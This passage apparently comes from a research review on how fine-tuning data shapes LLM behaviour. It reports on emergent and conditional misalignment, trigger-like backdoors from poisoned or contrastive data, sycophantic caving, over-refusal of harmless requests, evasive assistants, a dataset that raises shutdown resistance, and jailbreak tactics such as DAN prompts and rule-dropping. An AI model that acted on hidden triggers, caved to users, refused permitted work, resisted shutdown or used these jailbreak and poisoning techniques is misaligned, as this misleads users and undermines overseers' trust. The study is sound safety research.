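Broad misalignment can also return if a test prompt resembles the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They placed their eight questions inside a classroom message. It began "I'm preparing materials for my class" and ended with a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4.1, with results from the repeat run in brackets.

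| Who wrote the insecure code | Request in training | Plain question | Question in classroom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Plain task | 57.7% (35.8%) | 64.1% (43.9%) |
| Claude | For teaching | 0.2% (0.6%) | 8.0% (7.3%) |
| GPT-4.1 itself | Plain task | 28.7% (26.2%) | 44.5% (29.0%) |
| GPT-4.1 itself | For teaching | no figure | 0% (0.05%) |

With Claude's code, the classroom message raised the educational model's rate of misaligned answers from almost nothing to 8%. In the first run, 30% of its answers to a question about gender roles were misaligned. A safety test with plain questions would have missed this. The effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%.

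Inoculation through the system prompt can leave stranger triggers. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back in inoculated models with the prompt "You write secure code", although the training data contained insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues studied a dataset in which 90 answers, all to questions in a distinctive format, match Hitler's biography. Models trained on it without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of these gave the name in at most 1% of answers. With the training prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the training run. After training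 with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a method that uses an invented word in its system prompts. A system prompt mentioning "quarantine" raised the trained model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and negated versions of the inoculation prompt often still elicited bad behavior. Models can apparently learn to respond more to the words and form of a request than to its meaning.

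Inoculated models may also comply more readily with a direct request for the bad behavior. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. One of the two, Qwen 2.5, cheated more when told to and became more willing to follow harmful instructions in general. Their preliminary results suggest that protection may weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stops responding to the added request.

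### How good dialogues can create a trigger

In practice, developers mix bad examples with many good ones. This makes the default behavior look better, but it can also teach the model to misbehave when a request resembles the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous whenever the user asked for a fish dish and safe otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also trained GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code (20%) and ordinary helpful dialogues. The model seemed well behaved in the standard test, but 31.2% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked it to answer in the format of a Python string.

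In these cases the bad data would have done damage without the good data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a more surprising case, in which the bad examples do almost nothing by themselves. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, but earlier research had shown that such data can pass a model's traits to a copy of it. A copy trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone did not produce this effect, and removing the names from the prompts eliminated it.

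The added dialogues contain nothing wrong. What they supply is a contrast. In Michael's lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the German. Other users' lists show that the task does not, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which a user with the trigger name gets the trait to the extent

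L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task (a) and to the name (c). Because the task makes up much more of the input than the name, a is much smaller than c. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. The formula matches the overall pattern but does not explain why very large amounts of poisoned data can teach the trait without any clean data.

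An inoculation prompt can also come to trigger misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. They then built a training set of the same size in which only 20% of the examples were cheats. The rest were the untrained model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system prompt. Misalignment rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one. A developer who tested the cheating data separately would have found almost none of this increase. When general instructions from Alpaca replaced the honest answers, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 9.7%, and with math problems it was 6.0%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain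 because the models are small and each misalignment figure is the run's highest rate during training.

As in the rude-and-harmful example, the added dialogues tie the behavior to whatever still differs between the two kinds of example. Whether that improves the assistant depends on what the difference is. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses this effect to narrow the range of prompts that still trigger the bad behavior after inoculation. It pairs the clean examples with varied prompts, including unrelated statements and direct negations of the inoculation prompt, so that resemblance to that prompt no longer predicts the bad behavior.

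### Changed values or a changed context?

The classroom experiment shows that the request changes what the model is generally disposed to do, rather than only tying the same behavior to a trigger. Inside the classroom message, the misalignment rate was 8.0% for the educational model and 64.1% for the plain one. If the request had only tied the behavior to that context, the two models should have been equally misaligned there. The Hitler persona shows the opposite pattern, because restoring the inoculation prompt made the persona more frequent than it had been without inoculation.

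One likely reason for the difference is how fully the request accounts for the replies. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by having models write their own bad replies under the request. A model that receives the same request in training needs to change little to produce such replies. With GPT-4.1's own insecure code, the educational model showed almost no misalignment, even when tested with the classroom message. In another dataset, models gave obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the researchers restored this prompt after training, 2.1% of the answers from a DeepSeek model trained on its own replies were misaligned, compared with 18.4% after training on another model's replies. But the figures for Qwen3-32B were 15.1% and 16.1%, so training on a model's own replies does not reliably reduce misalignment. The use of a model's own replies may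 still help explain why Anthropic saw inoculation reduce emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model always trains on them.

Riché and Warncke have argued that any fixed training prompt can make behavior depend on that prompt, in which case part of the apparent benefit would come only from removing the prompt at test time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because placebo and unrelated prompts failed. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small, removable addition to the model's weights. They first train this adapter on examples of the unwanted behavior alone. They then attach it, frozen, while a second adapter learns from the flawed data, and discard the first adapter afterward. The first adapter supplies the unwanted behavior during training, as the request would,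 but users cannot restore it by typing a prompt.

The researchers compared adapters with inoculation prompting in three setups where prompting was known to leave triggers. After inoculation prompting, the bad behavior returned with prompts that negated the training prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or came from the same subject area. The basic adapter left no new triggers of these kinds. An automated search for harmful conversations also found none, though the researchers consider this weak evidence. Adapters also worked where a request could not elicit the behavior, such as hate speech from a model trained to refuse it. However, the basic adapter preserved less of the wanted behavior than prompting did. Confidence intervals were wide across all nine setups, so the overall advantage is uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests many of the triggers come from putting the explanation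 into the conversation, where a later user can supply something similar.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English request with a newly trained token, which they remove before deployment so that users cannot type it. The method reduced cheating but failed on sycophancy and harassment. Based on tests of the model's internal activity, they conclude that the method hides harmful behavior behind inputs that users cannot reach, rather than deleting it. That may be enough for a safe product, but it is weaker evidence that the model has acquired better values.

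Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that training on bad examples gives a model an evil character. They fine-tuned several open models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between its internal representation in the original model and the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such relation. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they rewrote the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same. This changed both the requests and the replies, so it does not isolate the effect of the requests.

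On this account, emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest for prompts like those in training. This explains why classroom messages and fishing trips bring bad behavior back, without assuming that the request made the model's character better or worse. But similarity between prompts doesn't easily explain the classroom results on its own. An ordinary question inside a classroom message should be at least as close to the educational training prompts as a bare question is to the plain coding tasks. Yet the educational model gave misaligned answers to 8.0% of the wrapped questions, while the plain model did so for 57.7% of the bare ones. The placebo prompt is also hard to explain this way, since it closely resembled a prompt that worked but gave no protection. The user's request seems to matter in addition to the similarity between training and test prompts.

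## Experiments that put opinions, pushback and hostility into the user's turns

Inoculation prompting pairs a bad reply with a request for it. Researchers have also tried the reverse, in which the user pushes toward a bad reply and the assistant gives a good one anyway.

### Opinions unrelated to the truth

In an early experiment at Google DeepMind, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and suitable replies, made Google's PaLM models more sycophantic (*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*). After instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often. They suspected that the training data never taught the model to tell a user's opinions from instructions, which would be a gap in the user turns.

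To fill it, they wrote synthetic prompts in which the user's opinion is independent of the truth. They took labeled examples from 17 public datasets, turned each into a true or false claim, and placed it in a template with an invented person. In one prompt, Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old Stanford professor with a PhD in linguistics, disagrees with the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. He then asks whether the model agrees with the claim, and the training reply is that it does. In other prompts the user is right. Across the whole set, the opinion doesn't predict the answer, so its constant λ would be zero in the model of Matton and colleagues.

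The method depends on a filtering step. Wei and colleagues removed the opinions from 100,000 prompts, asked each model about the bare claims, and dropped the prompts it got wrong. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, it can't find a pattern in the correct answers, and training may teach it to guess whenever a user states an opinion. Flan-PaLM-62B behaved erratically on a later arithmetic test after training on unfiltered prompts, and almost perfectly after training on filtered ones.

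After 1,000 steps of extra training, four Flan-PaLM models, ranging from 8 to 540 billion parameters, matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. In the arithmetic test, the user endorsed 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, all the models tended to give up their correct answers and agree. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all the sums, but the 8B model agreed with every one, perhaps because it was too small to judge the claims.

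These results compare each model with itself before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from practice at judging claims rather than from the opinions. Later work shows that well-designed user turns don't make up for poor replies. A DeepMind team fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions containing opinions, paired with old replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Afterward, the model resisted wrong suggestions 81.4% of the time, down from 86.0%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

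### The same reply with and without pressure

That team's own method, described in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), avoids old replies by recording the model's reply to a plain prompt. The team then wraps the prompt in text that pushes toward a worse answer, and trains the model to give its original reply to the wrapped version. For sycophancy, the wrapper is a user's stated preference for a wrong option. For jailbreaks, it might be a role-playing frame or a long list of harmless requests around the harmful one.

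This isolates the effect of the user's turn unusually well. If the model trained on its own replies to the plain prompts, it would on average learn nothing, because the mean of ∇ log π(y | x) is zero when the replies y are sampled from π. With the wrapper added, those replies are no longer what the model would have written, and everything the model learns comes from that mismatch.

A second version trains on the model's internal activations instead of on replies. It minimizes the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the plain one, over the closing tokens that the two prompts share. A preliminary test suggested that this could work: copying the plain prompt's activations into a small Gemma model as it read the wrapped prompt raised the rate at which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

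The table gives results for two of the five models they trained. They trained separately against sycophancy and against jailbreaks, so the first column of results comes from different copies of the models than the other two columns.

| Model | Consistency training | Resists a wrong suggestion | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests in jailbreak style answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
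| Gemma 3 27B | On replies | 79.5% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | On activations | 80.1% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On replies | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On activations | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

Training on replies nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks in Gemini, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests written in a similar style. The choice of training examples probably explains much of this. Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak, so every training reply was a refusal. These data fit the rules "refuse anything in a jailbreak wrapper" and "refuse harmful requests" equally well, just as the invented example didn't separate rudeness from harm. Adding harmless requests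 in the same wrappers, with helpful replies, would separate the two rules. The researchers expect that including harmless prompts would help, but they left them out to compare the methods on their own. Their test had only 105 such harmless requests, all chosen to look suspicious, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be much lower.

The method also depends on the model already behaving well on the plain prompt. If the model answers plain harmful requests, the method would make it consistently unsafe.

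### Users who are right and users who are wrong

In the sycophancy data of Irpan and colleagues, the user always favors a wrong answer. A model could do well on this data by disregarding users altogether, but it might then dismiss a user who has spotted a real mistake.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested what happens when training includes both kinds of user. The "users" were language models. Two small models debated trivia questions for up to four turns, arguing from logic, emotion or credibility. At each turn the researchers sampled several replies under different instructions, for example to be receptive or resistant, so that each debate grew into a tree. They scored a reply y by

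s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′)

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the replies y′ that directly follow it. A reply therefore earns credit for leading the debate toward the truth. Two replies to the same message that gave different answers formed a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the better reply.

Some training pairs reward the model for resisting a partner who is wrong, and others reward it for yielding to a partner who is right. The researchers trained one version of each model on the first kind, one on the second and one on an equal mix. All three training sets favor replies that lead to correct answers, but they differ in how often the partner is right. The comparison comes close to testing whether the mix of users matters when the replies stay good.

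The test also had equal numbers of right and wrong partners.

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Only yielding | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Only resisting | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
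| Llama 3.1 8B | Only yielding | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Only resisting | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Only yielding | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist made all three models less likely to accept corrections. When a partner supplied the right answer, the 70B model corrected 61.5% of its wrong answers before this training and 13.7% afterwards. It also got no better at keeping right answers, although its results varied widely between runs. The mixed training made both Llama models better at resisting than resist-only training did, probably because a model that sees both kinds of partner has to judge the answer instead of applying a fixed policy.

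When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only version lost just 0.4 points, but it started from 43.9% because in some runs it had learned to refuse to answer questions. A test that counts only abandoned answers would miss this low initial accuracy. The version with mixed training went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the 8B model with mixed training decides whether to change its answer. A simple regression predicted 96% of its decisions, and nearly all of that accuracy came from the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. This is a good result for trivia, where the model can often recognize the right answer even if it failed to produce it, but it is less reassuring for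 questions where the model assigns a higher probability to a false claim than to the truth.

Other recent work supports counting both the wrong answers a model corrects and the right answers it abandons. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that a challenge with no new information can help a model correct itself if the model has room to reason before answering. The balance between corrected and abandoned answers depends on how long the reply is allowed to be. The reinforcement learning method in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) starts from two situations, one where the user disputes a correct answer and one where the user's question contains an error. The user is wrong in both, so a separate test is needed to see whether the trained model accepts valid corrections.

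A simulated user could unintentionally introduce the opposite bias. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that real people push back more when the assistant challenges them, whereas the study's main GPT-based simulator mostly disputes statements it judges to be wrong. If a simulator objects to 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, an objection multiplies the odds that the assistant was wrong by 12, so an assistant trained with this simulator has good reason to give way. The same habit would work badly with people who object because they dislike the answer. Some of the other simulators in the study behaved more like people, so the choice of simulator may affect whether an assistant learns to yield.

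### Hostile and rejecting users

Hostility is separate from disagreement, since users can push back politely or be rude while accepting every answer. To measure the effect of hostility in training, an experimenter would train copies of one model on the same requests and replies, with polite users in one dataset and abusive users in the other. No published study appears to have done this, though researchers have varied users' tone when testing finished models.

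Tests of tone mostly find modest effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found that they generally answered very rude prompts less accurately than neutral or very polite ones, but the differences were statistically significant in only a few humanities subjects. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, scored 22,500 replies to prompts at five levels of politeness in three languages. Politeness improved quality by up to 11%, but not in every model or language. These results don't show whether the users in training made a model more or less sensitive to tone.

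*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) includes training on conversations in which the user keeps rejecting the assistant's answers. The researchers gave models impossible number puzzles and rejected every solution. Gemma's replies came to resemble distress, with apologies, self-criticism and sometimes incoherent pleading. A judge model rated frustration from 0 to 10, and over 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma reacted this way even though the rejections were not abusive and only stated that the answer was wrong. When the researchers replaced the rejections with messages such as "Continue", frustration stayed flat.

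Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models behaved much alike before assistant training, which raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they couldn't tell whether the users, the replies or the grader in Gemma's training caused the difference.

They could reduce the frustration, however. They added reassuring words to the user's messages, kept the calmest replies, and then removed the reassurance, much as consistency training moves a good reply to a harder prompt. They then paired 280 of these calm replies with frustrated replies to the same puzzles. After preference optimization on these pairs, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions, longer conversations, and aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic users.

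Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies did not work, although the data again included users who rejected the assistant's answers. It made the replies much longer, which may have left more room for emotional language. Practice with difficult users was evidently not enough, and most of the improvement from the paired data seems to have come from the contrast between a calm and a frustrated reply. It is unclear whether the rejections were necessary, because all but three of the 280 pairs came after at least one rejection.

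The clearest evidence that a model can learn to treat rude people worse comes from fine-tuning on stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting and the helper switches to subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. In the other 5,900, everyone is polite and the advice is good. An auditor model then played users seeking help with matters such as medicine, money and home safety. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on polite stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

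This supports the prediction that tests with polite users can miss bad replies tied to hostile users. In each training example, though, the user only asks for a story and the insults are in the assistant's reply, so this isn't an experiment on user turns. The stories also never show a helper who is insulted and still gives good advice. Adding such stories would test whether good examples with rude people can break the link between hostility and bad replies.

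Training on real logs could create a similar link. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Jailbreaks were concentrated in the first message, whereas insults and threats became more common as the conversation went on, and hostility was more likely just after the assistant had apologized. Angry users in these logs were often talking to an assistant that was already failing. Keeping such conversations unchanged pairs hostility with weak replies, and deleting them leaves the assistant with few examples of how to recover. Developers could avoid both problems by keeping the user turns and rewriting the replies.

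An experiment on tone would also need a finer measure than whether the assistant refuses. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) points out that an assistant can say it is ready to help whenever the user is, but do none of the work. A refusal count might record that reply as cooperative.

### Caving learned without any objections

The work on persuasion suggests that it matters how often the users who object are right. A study of the open OLMo 3 model shows that an assistant can learn to drop correct answers under pushback even when users almost never object in its training data.

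In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them answered correctly, then disputed each answer in 11 different ways. OLMo-3-7B gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimization. Yet only 4% of the preference data had more than one exchange. A search found just 11 examples in which the user made a factual correction. These users typically asked the assistant to add facts it had missed, and both the preferred and the rejected replies complied.

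The caving came from the choice of teacher models, which write the replies that another model learns from. For half of the preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model caves 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained a student model on this half alone, it caved 35% of the time. When they kept the same user turns but swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

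Preference optimization can transmit a trait in this way because it rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones. If teacher model C writes all the preferred replies and teacher model R writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is ln [p_C(y) / p_R(y)], the log-ratio of the probabilities the two teachers give a reply. The student moves toward C and away from R, even in situations the data don't contain. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of their caving rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone increased caving less than half as much as preference optimization did.

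The researchers looked for a more ordinary explanation and didn't find one. A judge model gave the preferred and rejected replies similar scores for agreement with the user. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. No small set of bad dialogues was responsible either. Removing the 60,000 most suspect pairs had little effect, and training on a random 75,000 of the 125,000 pairs with replies from the two Qwen models produced about the same caving rate as training on all the preference data.

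Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, show that such transfer is not rare. They used automated searches to collect 6,575 ordinary-looking training sets, each of about 150 dialogues, that change a model's behavior in an unrelated area. The sets cover eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. One of the search methods keeps real prompts and rewrites only the replies. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers picked out the side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A dataset only had to raise the behavior clearly above its normal rate to qualify, so many of the effects may be small.

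These findings are strong evidence that the user's side alone does not determine sycophancy. With the same users but different teachers, the rate of caving ranged from 0.6% to 35%. Irpan and colleagues found a smaller range in every model when they added pressure to the prompts, although the tests differed.

However, they don't make the users irrelevant. The OLMo data lack users who dispute correct answers, and the model seems to have learned how to respond to them from the teachers' habits instead. An experiment could add dialogues in which users dispute both right and wrong answers and get good replies, then measure whether these dialogues override the teachers' influence. The 0.6% figure may also reflect mere stubbornness, which this test can't detect because every question began with a correct answer.

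### Does less sycophancy bring more refusal?

A model that gives in to users to please them might also help with harmful requests for the same reason. If so, training it with flattering or insistent users could also make it better at refusing those requests.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested the link between sycophancy and refusal by fine-tuning three Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 sycophantic replies and 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they also added an internal activation associated with sycophancy during training and removed it before testing. The added activation plays much the same role as an inoculation prompt. The requests and replies were the same in every run, so the experiment did not vary the users.

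Sycophancy fell sharply, but the models did not become much more likely to refuse plain harmful requests. In the largest model, the share of sycophantic replies was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, while refusal was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal by 7.1. Pushing the activation the other way made all three models more sycophantic but did not consistently weaken refusal.

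The result changed when the researchers added about a sentence of pressure to the same 296 harmful requests, invoking praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic replies had cut refusal of these pressured requests by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points in the small, medium and large models. Selected versions trained with the added activation refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, so the small model refused more often than it had before fine-tuning. These versions came partly from exploratory changes to the training recipe, so the exact gains may not hold up in a new test.

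Sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests therefore seem to overlap mainly when the user makes approval part of the request. A plain request for something dangerous contains no opinion to flatter and no disappointment to avoid, and the model has to recognize that the request is harmful. Opinion and pushback data can't be expected to teach this skill, which depends more on which harmful and harmless requests appear in training.

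## Experiments on the mix of harmful, borderline and harmless requests

A red-team corpus can teach a model to refuse only if it includes refusals. The replies that Ganguli and colleagues released with their attacks range from safe to harmful, and many contain no refusal, as Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues point out in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). Researchers therefore often keep only the user turns and have another model write a refusal to each one. They then mix these pairs with ordinary requests and answers and fine-tune on the whole set.

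Such a mix can also teach the model to refuse harmless requests that look like attacks. Suppose the word "kill" occurs in 5% of the refused requests and 0.1% of the answered ones. In the model of Matton and colleagues, the word then multiplies the odds of refusal by 50, which raises the chance of refusing a question about killing weeds from, say, 10% to 85%. If the developer keeps the same harmful requests and refusals but adds harmless questions until the word occurs in 1% of the answered requests, the factor falls to 5 and the chance of refusal to 36%.

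### Evasive assistants and doses of refusals

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first collected 44,000 comparisons of replies to ordinary requests and 42,000 from red-teaming. Reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Models trained on both kinds of data learned to judge both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions.

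The resulting assistant was still evasive. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, it often refused to answer controversial questions and could keep evading for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers' ratings, which rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. The user turns may also have contributed to the prolonged evasion. Workers on the red-teaming task had little reason to return to ordinary requests after an attack, so the data probably contained few dialogues in which it was wrong to keep evading.

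Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of refusals in a model's training data. They took 2,000 questions from the red-team corpus, had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals, and rephrased each question as an instruction. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 dialogues from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mix. Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, less than 5% of the mix, made the model much less harmful without lowering its scores on general tests.

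After training on 2,000 safety examples, the largest number tested, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts like these. Their experiment can't confirm this, because each increase in safety examples added harmful requests and refusals at the same time.

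Another, smaller comparison changed only the user turns and kept the replies the same. The model trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the one trained on the instructions. A model that learns to refuse "How do I break into a house?" evidently doesn't always refuse to write a guide to breaking into a house. The grammatical form of the training requests partly determines what a model learns to refuse.

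Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why refusals of harmful and harmless requests tend to rise together. If one training step teaches the model to give reply y to request x, the effect on a different request x′ is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the step size, and G is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output scores on the training example. K measures how much the scores for the two requests depend on the same parameters, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The researchers apply the formula to the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. If K is large for a request about killing a person and one about killing a Python process, learning to refuse the first makes the model more likely to refuse the second.

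They estimated K during safety training for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless requests with alarming wording and 25 ordinary ones. The value for harmful and alarmingly worded requests stayed high throughout, so fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate them. The effect also partly extended to ordinary requests. In the early and middle stages of training, a small Qwen model assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

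### Leaving out one kind of request

The WildJailbreak dataset, described in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), includes harmless requests, which earlier red-team corpora lacked. It classifies requests as harmful or harmless, and as plain or adversarial (written in the style of a jailbreak).

| Kind of request | Number | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote requests in 13 categories of risk | A list of undercover agents working abroad |
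| Plain, harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote requests with alarming words or sensitive topics | How to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi |
| Adversarial, harmful | 82,728 | Models rewrote the plain harmful requests using jailbreak tactics | Filling in a named patient's therapy records for a supposed memory study |
| Adversarial, harmless | 78,706 | Models rewrote the plain harmless requests in the same way | Dropping earlier rules and explaining, in code words, why left-handed people face bias |

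The researchers took the jailbreak tactics from 16,854 adversarial prompts that real users wrote, collected from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4 identified the tactics in these prompts, such as opening with a content warning or disguising harm as humor. Merging duplicates left about 5,700 tactics, and each harmful rewrite combines two to seven of them. Each adversarial harmful request has the same refusal as its plain version, so only the user's turn differs. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers to the harmless requests.

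To find out what each kind of request contributes, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general dialogues without refusals, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version used 50,000 examples of each kind. The middle columns below show success rates for plain harmful requests, for new jailbreaks made by the same method, and for "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, an older family of jailbreaks written by people. The last two columns show refusal rates for harmless requests.

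| Safety data added | Plain attacks | New jailbreaks | DAN jailbreaks | XSTest refused | Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Both plain kinds | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
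| Both adversarial kinds | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

Models trained to refuse requests in one style did not fully learn to refuse the same kinds of content in another. Training on plain requests gave little protection against new jailbreaks, and training on adversarial requests gave weaker protection against plain attacks.

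Models trained without harmless adversarial examples refused more than half of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while models trained with them refused less than 3%. This supports Irpan and colleagues' suggestion that harmless prompts would reduce the over-refusal their consistency training caused. Leaving out the plain harmless examples mattered much less, raising refusals on XSTest from 6.4% to 10.4%. The 300,000 general dialogues probably already contained many plain harmless requests but few written like jailbreaks, so without the harmless adversarial examples, nearly every jailbreak-style example in training was a refusal.

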